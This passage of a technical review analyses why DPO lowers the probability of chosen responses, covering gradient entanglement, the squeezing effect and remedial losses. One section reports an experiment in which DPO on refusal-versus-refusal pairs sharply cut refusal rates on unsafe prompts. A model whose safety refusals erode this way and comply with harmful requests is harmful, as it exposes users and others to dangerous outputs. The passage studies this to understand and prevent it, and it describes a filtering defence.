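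SFT therefore seems to make the fall more likely without being its root cause. This may happen through gradient entanglement, because a shorter g⁺ lowers the threshold that g⁺ · g⁻ must exceed for the chosen response's probability to fall. Jian and colleagues likewise conclude that DPO is highly sensitive to the starting model and that biases from SFT can strongly affect it.

### Whether similarity and task difficulty compete

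Dividing the expression for the chosen response by ‖g⁺‖² separates the two explanations. Under DPO, the chosen response falls when

cosine similarity × (‖g⁻‖ / ‖g⁺‖) > 1

Chen, Wu and colleagues state the threshold in this form. The cosine measures the similarity of the gradients, and the ratio measures how much more easily the rejected response's log-probability changes. The table gives the changes in log-probability, in units of s, for several combinations of the two.

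| Length of g⁺ | Length of g⁻ | Cosine similarity | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | +4 | −9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.50 | +1 | −6 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.83 | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.83 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.83 | +4 | +1 |

If "easier" means that the rejected gradient is longer, the chosen response falls only when the rejected gradient is longer and the two gradients are similar. With dissimilar gradients, the chosen response rises even though the rejected one moves more than twice as far. With equally long gradients, similarity slows both changes but reverses neither. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that the two gradients usually have a positive cosine in practice, so a sufficiently longer rejected gradient can often make the chosen response fall.

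The margin also grows more slowly when the two responses are similar. It grows by 13, 7 and 3 in the first three rows, so similar pairs need more training to reach the same margin. In the third row, the chosen response's log-probability falls by a third of a nat for every nat of margin gained. If these rates stayed constant, it would fall by about 6.7 nats as the margin grew by 20.

The explanations do compete if suppression is supposed to be easier for every pair. Entanglement predicts that a chosen response with a much longer gradient than the rejected one will rise more than the rejected one falls. The Mistral run fits this prediction, although Yuan and colleagues do not report its gradient lengths. Yan and colleagues' 33-billion-parameter run also fits, since its unlikely chosen solutions rose twice as far as the rejected ones fell. These formulas leave out the token-level feedback described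 earlier, which builds up over many steps, so a real advantage for suppression could still emerge later in training.

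## Where the lost probability goes and whether the drift does harm

Users will hardly notice if a chosen response loses probability to a paraphrase of itself, but they will notice if it loses probability to an answer with the opposite meaning. The fourth premise of the task-difficulty view covers both cases, since it is only that the lost probability goes to responses absent from the training data. In more specific accounts, the probability may scatter over unseen responses, collect on whatever output was already most likely, or move to outputs favoured by the geometry of the model's internal vectors.

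### Scattering over unseen responses

Yan and colleagues saw probability spread to responses outside the dataset in their toy model, and they call this a dispersion effect. Cho and colleagues summed the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, found that the total falls under DPO, and concluded that probability moves to responses outside the data.

Since probabilities only have to sum to one, both observations are consistent with a million responses each gaining a little probability or one response gaining all of it. A single pair of long responses also has almost no probability to lose, so finding where the lost probability goes requires looking at the model's whole distribution.

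### The squeezing effect in a single softmax

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, argue that the probability concentrates. Their squeezing effect comes from the way a softmax responds when training pushes one output down. They analyse a model that picks a single token, with a fixed hidden embedding and a trainable last layer. A step of size s that lowers the rejected token's log-probability changes the logits by these amounts:

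rejected token: −s · (1 − p(rejected))

any other token i: +s · p(i)

When training pushes down a rejected token, every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own probability, so the most likely of them gets the largest boost. The softmax then rescales the probabilities to sum to one, so a token with only a small boost can end up less likely than before.

In this example, four tokens, A to D, have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Pushing down D, the least likely token, with a step of s = 1 changes their logits by +0.60, +0.25, +0.10 and −0.95. The last column shows the effect of pushing down A with the same step instead.

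| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.708 | 0.454 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.362 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.072 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.059 |

When training pushes token D down, D loses less than 0.04 in probability, but A gains almost 0.11. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which nobody rejected. When training pushes A down, all the other tokens gain probability, and B gains the most.

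For small steps there is a simple rule. A token other than the rejected one gains probability if

p(i) > Σ p² − p(rejected)

where the sum runs over all tokens, including the rejected one. The sum of squares is 0.435 in the example. With D rejected, the threshold is 0.385, and only A exceeds it. With A rejected, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains. A peaked distribution raises the threshold and an unlikely rejected token barely lowers it, so the squeeze is strongest when training pushes down something the model was already unlikely to write.

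Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains. They describe their other findings as trends. In a simulation with 50 classes, most of the probability started on classes 5 to 11. Pushing down class 11, the most likely, moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10. Pushing down class 42, which started with a probability near 10⁻⁵, moved probability to class 11, and even classes 6, 9 and 10 lost much of theirs. They compare the first case to on-policy training, where the model could have written the rejected response itself, and the second to off-policy training.

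Mouiche and Bahi repeated the simulation and found that the probabilities moved in the same direction, but only by about three parts in a million when they pushed down a very unlikely class. If the top class already holds nearly all the probability, it can gain almost no more.

The analysis covers only the downward push. DPO's upward push on the chosen token lowers every other logit, which offsets the squeeze when both tokens follow the same text. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this and expect the squeeze to dominate when the tokens follow dissimilar text.

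At a position in the rejected response, the upward changes to the other tokens' logits add up to s · (1 − p), where p is the rejected token's probability. At a position in the chosen response, the downward changes add up to the same expression, with p as the chosen token's probability. If the rejected token has probability 0.05 and the chosen one 0.80, the totals are 0.95s and 0.20s. This rough calculation suggests that the squeeze should dominate where these changes carry over between contexts, and that SFT on the chosen responses widens the gap. This fits Ren and Sutherland's finding that all the responses they tracked lost probability faster under DPO after ten passes of SFT than after one.

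### Tracking responses outside the training pairs

To look for squeezing in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked texts outside the pairs, including ChatGPT's paraphrases of both responses, answers to other prompts, unrelated English sentences and random words.

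Under DPO, every tracked text eventually became less likely. The rejected responses fell fastest, followed by their paraphrases, the paraphrases of the chosen responses, and then the chosen responses themselves. Training on a response therefore also affects similar wording. The paraphrases of the chosen responses lost more probability than the originals, which is evidence against the most reassuring explanation of drift, that a chosen response loses probability to its own paraphrases. However, the comparison included only two ChatGPT paraphrases of each response, and other rewordings may have gained probability.

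Ren and Sutherland found the gain in the model's most confident predictions. They gave the model the chosen response one token at a time, recorded the log-probability of its top-ranked token at each position, and added these up. The total rose from −113 to −63 nats over eight passes of DPO. In SFT, the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves rose by less, from −130 to −90.

This total rose because next-token predictions became more peaked. In a 100-token response, a rise from −113 to −63 would take the typical top token from a probability of about 0.32 to about 0.53. The chosen responses lost probability overall, so some of the tokens that gained probability must be ones that the chosen responses do not contain. The total is not the log-probability of an answer the model would write, because each prediction follows the chosen text rather than the model's own earlier picks, and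 a different token may rank first later in training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that probability became concentrated on particular tokens, but it does not identify a complete response that gained probability.

A smaller test in *Stable Preference Optimization* did track a complete response. The team sampled 500 responses from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model and used the five most probable correct ones as chosen responses and five incorrect ones as rejected. The model's most probable response was not a preferred one, and they left it out of the training pairs. DPO still made it more likely. The chosen responses also became more likely, so an already likely output can gain probability without likelihood displacement.

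Squeezing also occurs without preference pairs. *SPS* (2026) describes it in reinforcement learning, where penalising tokens of negligible probability barely lowers their probability but moves probability from other unlikely tokens to the dominant ones, which makes the model's output less diverse.

### Measurements on Pythia-410M

Mouiche and Bahi measured all of these changes in their Pythia-410M run. The chosen and rejected figures appeared earlier, and the other two are for changes outside the pairs.

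| Tracked text | Change in log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|
| Most confident output | +5.85 |
| Chosen responses | −11.90 |
| Rejected responses | −26.35 |
| Unrelated responses | −27.55 |

The unrelated responses fell slightly more than the rejected ones, although the loss has no term that pushes them down. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the lost probability spreads evenly over other responses, because unrelated responses should then gain.

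It also complicates premise 3, that training widens the margin mainly by lowering rejected responses. Measured against the reference model, the fall in rejected responses accounts for more than the whole margin. But compared with unrelated responses, the chosen ones ended almost 16 nats higher and the rejected ones only about 1 nat higher, so the margin could equally be attributed to protecting the chosen responses during a general decline. Unrelated text is an imperfect baseline, because text with many improbable tokens can lose a lot of nats without losing much probability. Paraphrases are a fairer comparison, and in Ren and Sutherland's runs the rejected responses fell faster than their own paraphrases. DPO therefore suppresses rejected responses specifically, but by less than their total fall.

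The run also tests the squeezing account. If pushing down unlikely responses causes the general decline, making the rejected responses more likely beforehand should reduce it. Extended SFT makes them more likely, and unrelated responses then fell by 20.27 nats instead of 27.55. But the chosen responses fell at least as much as they did without extended SFT, so squeezing can't be the only reason for their decline.

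The decline varies widely between models. On the same dataset, Anthropic-HH, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 6.24 nats in Qwen1.5 and only 0.06 in LLaMA, both 7-billion-parameter models. LLaMA's rejected responses also fell little, by 0.88 nats. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA's chosen responses gained 1.13 nats. The Pythia figures show how severe the drift can be, but they are a poor guide to its typical size.

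### When the probability goes to the opposite answer

The squeezing analysis leaves out what the tokens mean. In Razin and colleagues' account, meaning can matter because it affects the model's internal vectors. They prove that, for single-token answers, the tokens that gain the most probability are those whose unembeddings extend furthest in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected one's. When the two tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels much of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with what made the chosen answer good.

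Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Their single-prompt experiments produced both kinds, and showed that the size of the fall in the chosen response's probability is a poor guide to its harm. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" caused the largest fall, but the tokens that gained were the lowercase "yes" and versions with a leading space, which a user would read as the same answer. Training the same model to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" caused a smaller fall, but the tokens that gained included "No" and "Never". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes".

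They then tested whether this could undo safety training. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and sampled two responses to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of the prompts. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them. Both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal over another.

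After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Both models showed similar drops on held-out prompts. The average log-probability of the preferred responses also fell. The training did not reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the result.

Squeezing, the concentration of probability on the most likely output, does not easily explain this result either. Llama's most common kind of answer was a refusal, so if probability had collected there, the refusal rate would have risen. Squeezing can account for the result only if lowering the probability of one refusal also lowers that of the others, leaving compliance as the most likely alternative. Why refusals would fall together is a question about shared internal vectors, as in Razin and colleagues'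 account. The pairs were also on-policy, whereas Ren and Sutherland expect the worst squeezing from off-policy data.

The lost probability does not always go to the opposite kind of answer. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which both responses complied with the unsafe request, the chosen responses again lost probability, but the models refused less often, whereas they should have refused more often if the probability had gone to refusals. The team writes that it is difficult to describe in general which long responses will gain probability.

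There is better evidence that the similarity between the two responses in a pair matters. When Razin and colleagues trained on human-labelled responses from a variety of other models, the preferred responses became more likely and refusal rates did not collapse. Keeping only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores also prevented the collapse, and keeping up to 15% gave similar results. When they kept more than that, refusal rates fell again. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have higher scores than pairs with one of each.

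### What the task-difficulty view predicts

The task-difficulty view explains why the rejected response loses probability, but not where that probability goes. Its central intuition is that a model can avoid a bad answer by writing almost anything else. This most naturally suggests that the lost probability scatters across many outputs, because it gives no reason for one alternative to gain more than another. The measurements on Pythia and Qwen1.5 do not fit that pattern, but they do not refute the view, because all four of its premises could be true even if a single output received all the lost probability.

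The squeezing effect could extend this view by explaining where the lost probability goes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) restates the effect as a global force triggered by strong downward pushes on improbable responses. Suppression could then be the easier task, while the softmax determines which outputs gain probability. The model would drift towards the outputs that were already most probable rather than towards arbitrary text. But the refusal experiment would still need a separate explanation, since its result depended on how similar the two responses were.

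### Does the model write worse answers?

If DPO moves probability towards answers that were already the most probable, it could improve the output even when neither response in a pair is very good. On mathematics problems, for example, the most probable of several sampled answers is often better than one picked at random. The fall in the chosen response's probability would then be a harmless side effect. This may be part of why offline DPO works as well as it does, but it cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, developers could improve a model by lowering the probability of arbitrary text, without any preference labels. Concentrating probability also doesn't help when the most probable answer is wrong.

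Ren and Sutherland trained two copies of Qwen1.5-1.8B on Anthropic-HH, one with ordinary SFT and one with extended SFT, and then ran identical DPO on both. The copy with extended SFT had less squeezing. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared the two models' answers to about 1,000 test questions.

| Passes of DPO | Extended SFT preferred by GPT-3.5 | Extended SFT preferred by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
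| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The model with less squeezing started slightly behind and won after DPO, although Claude's preference after two passes is within sampling error of a tie. The extra SFT data alone did not make it better, since it started behind. But it may have had more to gain from DPO, because its SFT stage had trained it to imitate rejected responses. Ren and Sutherland also report that it repeated phrases less often, a failure one would expect from overly peaked predictions.

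In the same experiment, squeezing did not cancel the benefits of DPO. After four passes, the two judges preferred the ordinary model to its SFT checkpoint in 67.3% and 64.1% of comparisons.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, asked more directly whether models that assign chosen responses a higher probability also produce better output. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and the 35-billion-parameter Command R with DPO and two related losses, using six settings for each loss. At regular intervals, they recorded the average log-probability per token of held-out chosen responses. They also used a reward model to compare their models' answers to 433 prompts with those of competitors such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and estimate the probability of winning.

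Models with a higher chosen log-probability, or a wider gap between chosen and rejected responses, did not reliably have a higher chance of winning. The best results tended to lie in the middle of the range. A curve with a single bend fitted the relationship better than a straight line, reducing the typical error by about 24% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger. Models that gave chosen responses a lower probability also used more varied wording across prompts. Shi and colleagues suggest that this variety helps up to a point, beyond which the model begins to choose tokens people do not want. These results show that keeping the chosen probability as high as possible is a poor goal in itself, but they are correlations across runs that also differ in their loss, settings and training time, so they do not show that lowering it improves a model.

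Shi and colleagues also looked for signs that the decline had gone too far. They measured the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when their probabilities are similar and low when one dominates. Under DPO, this entropy rose early in training and later fell, often turning at about the time the win probability did. With one of the other losses, the entropy kept rising while the ten tokens' combined probability fell and the output became more random. They treat a fall in either the entropy or the combined probability as a warning sign.

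The turn in entropy suggests that scattering and concentration may be successive stages of the same run. Predictions would first flatten as the chosen tokens lose probability to close competitors, then sharpen around those competitors. This would fit Ren and Sutherland's eight-pass runs, where the top tokens gained a lot of probability. Training for a single pass does not necessarily avoid the turn, though. Shi and colleagues saw it in runs of at most one pass, but their peak learning rate was at least ten times the one Ren and Sutherland report for their SFT-then-DPO comparison.

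Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, argue that the decline is part of learning to follow instructions well. They define a distribution that describes what training changed:

q(y) = [π(y) / π₀(y)] / Z

Here Z is the sum of the ratios over all responses. The distribution q gives the most weight to responses whose probability rose by the largest factor. Won and colleagues claim that if q has higher entropy than the reference model, training has smoothed the model, spreading probability away from its peaks. Chosen responses often lie near those peaks, so they become less likely. In their account, preferences about general helpfulness have high entropy because they involve many qualities at once.

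Their estimates fit this. On UltraFeedback, the reference model had an entropy of about 374 nats, while the distribution implied by the preferences had between 464 and 696, depending on β. On a second dataset, Magpie-Pro, the reference model had 418 nats and the implied distribution had between 694 and 882. The log-probability of chosen responses fell during DPO on both datasets.

However, high entropy in q does not establish smoothing. Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and training changes them to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The model has become sharper, with its entropy falling from 0.90 to 0.75 nats. Yet q is 0.47, 0.33 and 0.20, with an entropy of 1.04 nats, higher than the reference model's. Any small change, whether it sharpens or smooths the model, makes the ratios nearly equal and so gives q a high entropy. The estimates are compatible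 with smoothing but do not rule out squeezing.

Won and colleagues' comparison of training methods is more informative. They built a DPO variant called DPO-PG, which adjusts each update so that the chosen response becomes more likely while the rejected one does not. They trained Mistral 7B with DPO-PG and standard DPO on two datasets and tested it on Arena-Hard and Wild-Bench, two benchmarks of open-ended requests. The ranges below cover four values of β for standard DPO.

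| Dataset and method | Arena-Hard win rate | Wild-Bench rating |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Pro, DPO | 18.5–23.4% | 1141.7–1146.9 |
| Magpie-Pro, DPO-PG | 19.6% | 1130.1 |
| Magpie-G27, DPO | 25.4–30.0% | 1136.9–1148.7 |
| Magpie-G27, DPO-PG | 24.0% | 1130.1 |

On open-ended requests, DPO-PG, which prevents the fall, scored below standard DPO in every comparison except the Arena-Hard result on Magpie-Pro with β = 0.2. DPO-PG did better on eight question-answering benchmarks, most of which test knowledge and reasoning. Shi and colleagues similarly found that models that gave chosen responses a higher probability recalled facts more accurately on two sets of trivia questions. A fall in the probability of chosen responses may therefore do little harm in open-ended writing but make a model less reliable on questions with one right answer.

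## What happens when the two sides are weighted differently

Modified losses such as DPO-PG also test what causes likelihood displacement. If chosen responses become less likely because suppressing rejected ones is easier than boosting chosen ones, then limiting suppression should make chosen responses more likely and improve the model's answers. The likelihood of chosen responses usually does recover, but the model's answers improve much less reliably, and most of the recoveries have more than one possible explanation.

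### What different weights should do

Suppose a loss pushes the chosen response up with weight a and the rejected one down with weight b. DPO has a = b = 1. The earlier formulas for a small training step become

chosen: s · (a‖g⁺‖² − b g⁺ · g⁻)

rejected: s · (a g⁺ · g⁻ − b‖g⁻‖²)

The probability of the chosen response now falls only if the cosine similarity of the gradients, multiplied by ‖g⁻‖ / ‖g⁺‖, exceeds a/b. The table uses the earlier example, in which the gradients have squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5. It keeps a at 1 and gives the changes in units of s.

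| Weight on rejected response (b) | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 0.7 | +0.5 | −1.3 | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 0 | +4 | +5 | −1 |

Reducing b modestly makes the chosen response rise instead of fall, but the margin grows more slowly. A larger reduction makes the rejected response rise too. The bottom row is SFT on the chosen response alone, which raises the rejected response even more than the chosen one.

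If the two gradients were orthogonal (g⁺ · g⁻ = 0), changing b would not immediately affect the chosen response. It could help only later, by slowing the margin's growth and so keeping DPO's gradient weight large for longer. An immediate gain for the chosen response is therefore evidence of gradient entanglement, whether or not suppressing rejected responses is easier than boosting chosen ones.

### A fixed discount on rejected responses

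*DPO-Shift* multiplies Δ⁻ in the DPO loss by a factor f below one. The paper proves that this raises the chosen response's log-probability, compared with an ordinary DPO step, by an amount proportional to (1 − f) · g⁺ · g⁻. In Llama 3 8B after SFT, g⁺ · g⁻ was positive for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs, so reducing the weight on Δ⁻ helps most chosen responses through the overlap between gradients, as the entanglement account predicts.

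In the same measurements, ‖g⁻‖² exceeded the product in 81.7% of pairs. In the other 18.3%, a DPO step on that pair alone would not lower the rejected response's probability and would usually raise it, so suppression is not easier than boosting for every pair.

Even a slight discount had a large effect over a full run. On held-out chosen responses, perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) was 19.0 under DPO and 4.5 with f = 0.95. The difference, about 1.4 nats per token, seems too large for a 5% weaker push to produce directly. A likelier reason is that the discounted loss, unlike DPO's, rises when both responses' log-probabilities fall by the same amount. With f = 0.95, lowering both by 50 nats takes 2.5 nats off the margin that enters the loss. With f = 1.05, the same fall adds 2.5 nats, and a Llama 3 8B model trained that way soon produced unreadable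 text. These results support premise 1, that only the margin counts, but they do not favour one explanation over another because every explanation needs that premise.

The gains in probability did not lead to better answers. GPT-4o scored the models from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions.

| Factor f | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| 0.7 | 6.500 | 6.581 |
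| 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.513 | 6.875 |

Smaller values of f made chosen responses more likely, but the smallest values gave clearly worse answers than DPO. With f fixed at 0.95, neither model improved on its DPO score. Raising f gradually from 0.95 to 1 during training gave Qwen its best result, 7.044. DPO-Shift did better in a second test, where a judge compared its answers with DPO's. However, the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and based its ratings partly on how close each model's answer came to it, which favours a method that makes chosen responses more likely.

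### Limits that tighten as the rejected response falls

Cho and colleagues limit how much suppression can contribute. Their loss replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities, weighted equally in the main experiments. This mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability, so suppressing the rejected response can add at most 0.69 nats to the margin. The push on the rejected response starts half as strong as the push on the chosen one, and drops below 5% of it once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by three nats. After that, the loss works almost like SFT on the chosen response, with a weight that shrinks as that response becomes more likely.

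The bounded loss raised the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 25.25 under DPO to 27.15. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 72.73 to 74.28. In a separate run on reasoning data, the smaller model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 27.45% to 29.95%. Although all three scores rose, IFEval has only 541 prompts and each setting had a single run, so the gains could be partly noise. They could also come from either weakening suppression or making boosting supply nearly all of the margin, since the loss does both.

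Mouiche and Bahi multiply Δ⁻ by a gate that shrinks as the rejected response's tokens become improbable. The gate also reduces the margin in the loss, which keeps the weight on the whole pair large for longer. Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen response has not moved, and the rejected one has fallen by 20 nats. DPO's weight is then 0.119 on both sides. The version of the gate that uses the tenth percentile of token probabilities never drops below 0.438, and at that value the weight is 0.294 on the chosen response and 0.129 on the rejected one. The gate barely changes the push on the rejected response but makes the push on the chosen one 2.5 times as strong, so a method designed to limit suppression can work mainly by prolonging the boost.

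Their Pythia-410M experiment compares the gate with several other methods. The table gives changes in log-probability, in nats.

| Method | Margin | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO, average probability | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
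| Gated DPO, tenth percentile | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

IPO is the most informative comparison. It uses a squared loss with a finite target for the margin, so it stops pushing a pair apart once the margin reaches that target. Like DPO, it depends only on the margin and pushes equally hard on both log-probabilities. Yet the log-probability of chosen responses fell by only 0.95 nats under IPO, compared with 11.90 under DPO. At the same final margin, the gate recovered about two nats more. Most of the recovery therefore did not require unequal weights, which suggests that the damage accumulates as training keeps widening margins that are already large. Token-level feedback, squeezing and repeated entanglement could all produce this pattern. However, a small final margin is not enough by itself to prevent the drop. Chosen responses fell just as far after extended SFT, although that run started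 from a different model.

DPO-Shift barely helped here, though it had a large effect on perplexity in the earlier experiment. Cal-DPO ties implicit rewards to fixed targets, so its loss penalizes lowering the probability of both responses together.

Mouiche and Bahi also used two GPT models to compare answers from gated and ungated versions. The gated versions won all 32 comparisons, with win rates between 52.0% and 68.7%, but every comparison used the same 30 prompts, too few to show that the answers improved in general.

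*ACPO* weakens the push on rejected responses once the margin passes a target that grows with response length. In the image-and-text models described earlier, the chosen response's implicit reward ended near +10, compared with +2 under DPO, and the rejected response's ended near −20, compared with −25. Boosting the chosen response supplied a third of the margin, up from about 7% under DPO, so the difficulty of the task did not limit boosting to that smaller share.

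On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.48 before tuning, 86.89 after DPO and 89.22 after ACPO. DPO-Shift reached 89.00 with roughly half of ACPO's gain in chosen reward, but for the 8-billion-parameter model it scored no better than DPO. The training data is private, which makes the result hard to check.

### A loss that relies more on suppression

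The loss that Pipano and colleagues derived by replacing the KL penalty separates how much of the margin comes from suppression and how far suppression goes, which the other methods mix. In effect, it replaces each Δ in the DPO loss with Δ · e^(−Δ). A chosen response can then add at most 0.37 to the difference inside the loss, when its log-probability has risen by one nat, whereas a rejected response that falls by five nats adds 742.

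Nearly all of the reduction in loss must therefore come from suppression. If the log-probability of the chosen response has not changed and that of the rejected one has fallen by two nats, the push on the rejected response is 22 times as strong as the push on the chosen one. Chosen responses still fell less under this loss than under DPO, although they should have fallen more if easy suppression were enough to cause displacement. Of the chosen responses that fell in the first pass over the data, only 4.21% kept falling in each of the next three, compared with nearly all under DPO.

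The likely reason is that the new loss requires very little suppression. With the experiment's β of 0.01, a five-nat fall in the rejected response's log-probability cuts the pair's weight to about 0.0006, while DPO's weight would still be 0.49. Training on that pair therefore almost stops before the log-probability has fallen far. Like the IPO result, this suggests that the total distance matters more than whether the margin comes from the chosen or the rejected response. The loss's stronger pull toward the reference, noted earlier, may also have helped.

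The effect on the summaries depended on how long the models were trained. After one pass, GPT-4 preferred the new model's summaries to the starting model's 50.8% of the time, and preferred DPO's to the starting model's 51.8% of the time. The new model and DPO had nearly identical MT-Bench scores, at 7.924 and 7.925. After four passes, the new model still won 51.0% of comparisons with the starting model, but DPO won only 34.7%. The greater displacement under DPO did no measurable harm after one pass, but may have contributed to the later drop. The new model never did much better than the starting model, so it may have stayed stable partly because it changed little.

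### Extra support for the chosen response

An SFT-style term adds a constant upward push on the chosen response and doesn't change the push on the rejected one. The size of the added push depends on whether the term sums or averages over the response's tokens. With β = 0.1, DPO begins with a push of 0.05 on each side. In the formula that Cho and colleagues analyse, which sums, a term with coefficient 1 adds a push of 1 on the chosen side, so a/b starts at 21. The ratio then grows as DPO's own push fades. If the term instead averages over the tokens of a 200-token response, it adds only 0.005, and a/b starts at 1.1.

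DPO-Positive, the remedy from the *Smaug* paper, adds a penalty to the DPO loss when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. The penalty multiplies the upward push on that response by 1 + λ, where λ sets the penalty's strength. This helps keep the chosen response from falling below its reference probability, but above that probability the loss is identical to DPO's.

In Cho and colleagues' tests, both remedies gave mixed results. The SFT-style term raised IFEval scores slightly for both models but lowered the smaller model's mathematics accuracy to 26.91%. DPO-Positive raised the smaller model's accuracy to 29.04% but slightly lowered the larger model's IFEval score.

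*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* compared the same remedies in three models trained on UltraFeedback. In the table, "chat" is the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, and "general" is the average score on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. The last row shows the paper's own method.

| Loss | Mistral 7B: chat | Mistral 7B: general | Llama 3.1 8B: chat | Llama 3.1 8B: general | OLMo 7B: chat | OLMo 7B: general |
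|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 18.2 | 64.9 | 18.8 | 68.2 | 4.5 | 61.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 | 62.1 | 21.7 | 65.0 | 9.0 | 59.9 |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1 | 68.8 | 4.1 | 68.7 | 2.7 | 56.6 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 | 65.8 | 15.9 | 69.6 | 4.4 | 62.8 |
| Normalised DPO | 25.5 | 64.0 | 25.0 | 71.2 | 9.9 | 62.2 |

Both ways of supporting the chosen response scored below DPO on chat in all three models, but above it on the general benchmarks in five of six cases. Won and colleagues found a similar split with DPO-PG. If the falling probability of chosen responses were DPO's main limitation, these remedies should have improved chat scores as well.

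Llama's chat score was especially poor with the SFT-style term, yet a similar term had clearly improved mathematics accuracy for Pang and colleagues. The source of the chosen responses may explain the difference, because making a response more likely improves a model only if that response is better than what the model would otherwise write. Pang and colleagues boosted correct solutions that the model had written itself. The responses in UltraFeedback come from various other models, and Llama 3.1 may already write better chat answers than many of those models do.

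The SFT-style term also reduced the share of UltraFeedback pairs that Llama ordered correctly, from 74.7% under DPO to 37.7%, which is worse than guessing. The bottom row of the first table shows a possible cause. When the upward push is much stronger and the gradients overlap, the rejected response can gain more than the chosen one.

### Tying the two probabilities together

Normalised DPO adds a penalty when the combined probability of the two responses moves away from its reference value. It uses length-normalised probabilities, the geometric mean of each response's token probabilities. The penalty is

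λ · (log [(p⁺ + p⁻) / (p₀⁺ + p₀⁻)])²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are these means for the chosen and rejected responses, p₀⁺ and p₀⁻ are their reference values, and λ sets the strength. If both means start at 0.5 and the rejected one falls to 0.3, the penalty disappears only if the chosen one rises to 0.7. Unlike an SFT-style term, it stops pushing once the sum is back at its reference value.

The penalty mainly stops the probabilities of both responses from falling together. The paper presents it as conserving probability, so that responses outside the pair keep theirs, but geometric means are not the probabilities of whole responses. The combined probability of two long responses is so small that holding it constant would put almost no limit on what happens to all the others.

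In Llama, the new method kept the chosen responses' probability roughly steady and reduced the sharp falls at outlier tokens. The abstract reports a relative gain of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2, but the scores in the paper's table, 21.72 for DPO and 24.97 for the new method, give about 15%. The reported gain of more than 9% on general benchmarks matches the table.

Length normalisation alone cannot explain the improvement, because removing the penalty while keeping the normalisation lowered AlpacaEval scores. The penalty worked less well with SimPO, a related method that has no reference model, where Llama's chat score fell from 26.74 to 25.54, although its general score rose.

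This is good evidence that allowing training to lower the probabilities of both responses can do harm. It does not show why training lowers both, since the penalty would counter the effect whether it came from entanglement, squeezing or an advantage for suppression.

### Changing the pairs instead of the loss

Filtering the data tests the explanations more directly because it doesn't change the loss, which still weights the chosen and rejected responses equally. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues compared their CHES filter with an SFT-style term added to the loss. Both prevented the drop in refusal rates that ordinary DPO caused, but the filter raised the rates more.

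This favours the entanglement account, which predicts that removing pairs with overlapping representations will help even if suppression is as easy as before. However, the pairs that the filter kept more often contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer, so they also gave the model a clearer training signal about refusing. Comparing them with a random selection of pairs that has the same mix of refusals and compliant answers would separate the two effects.

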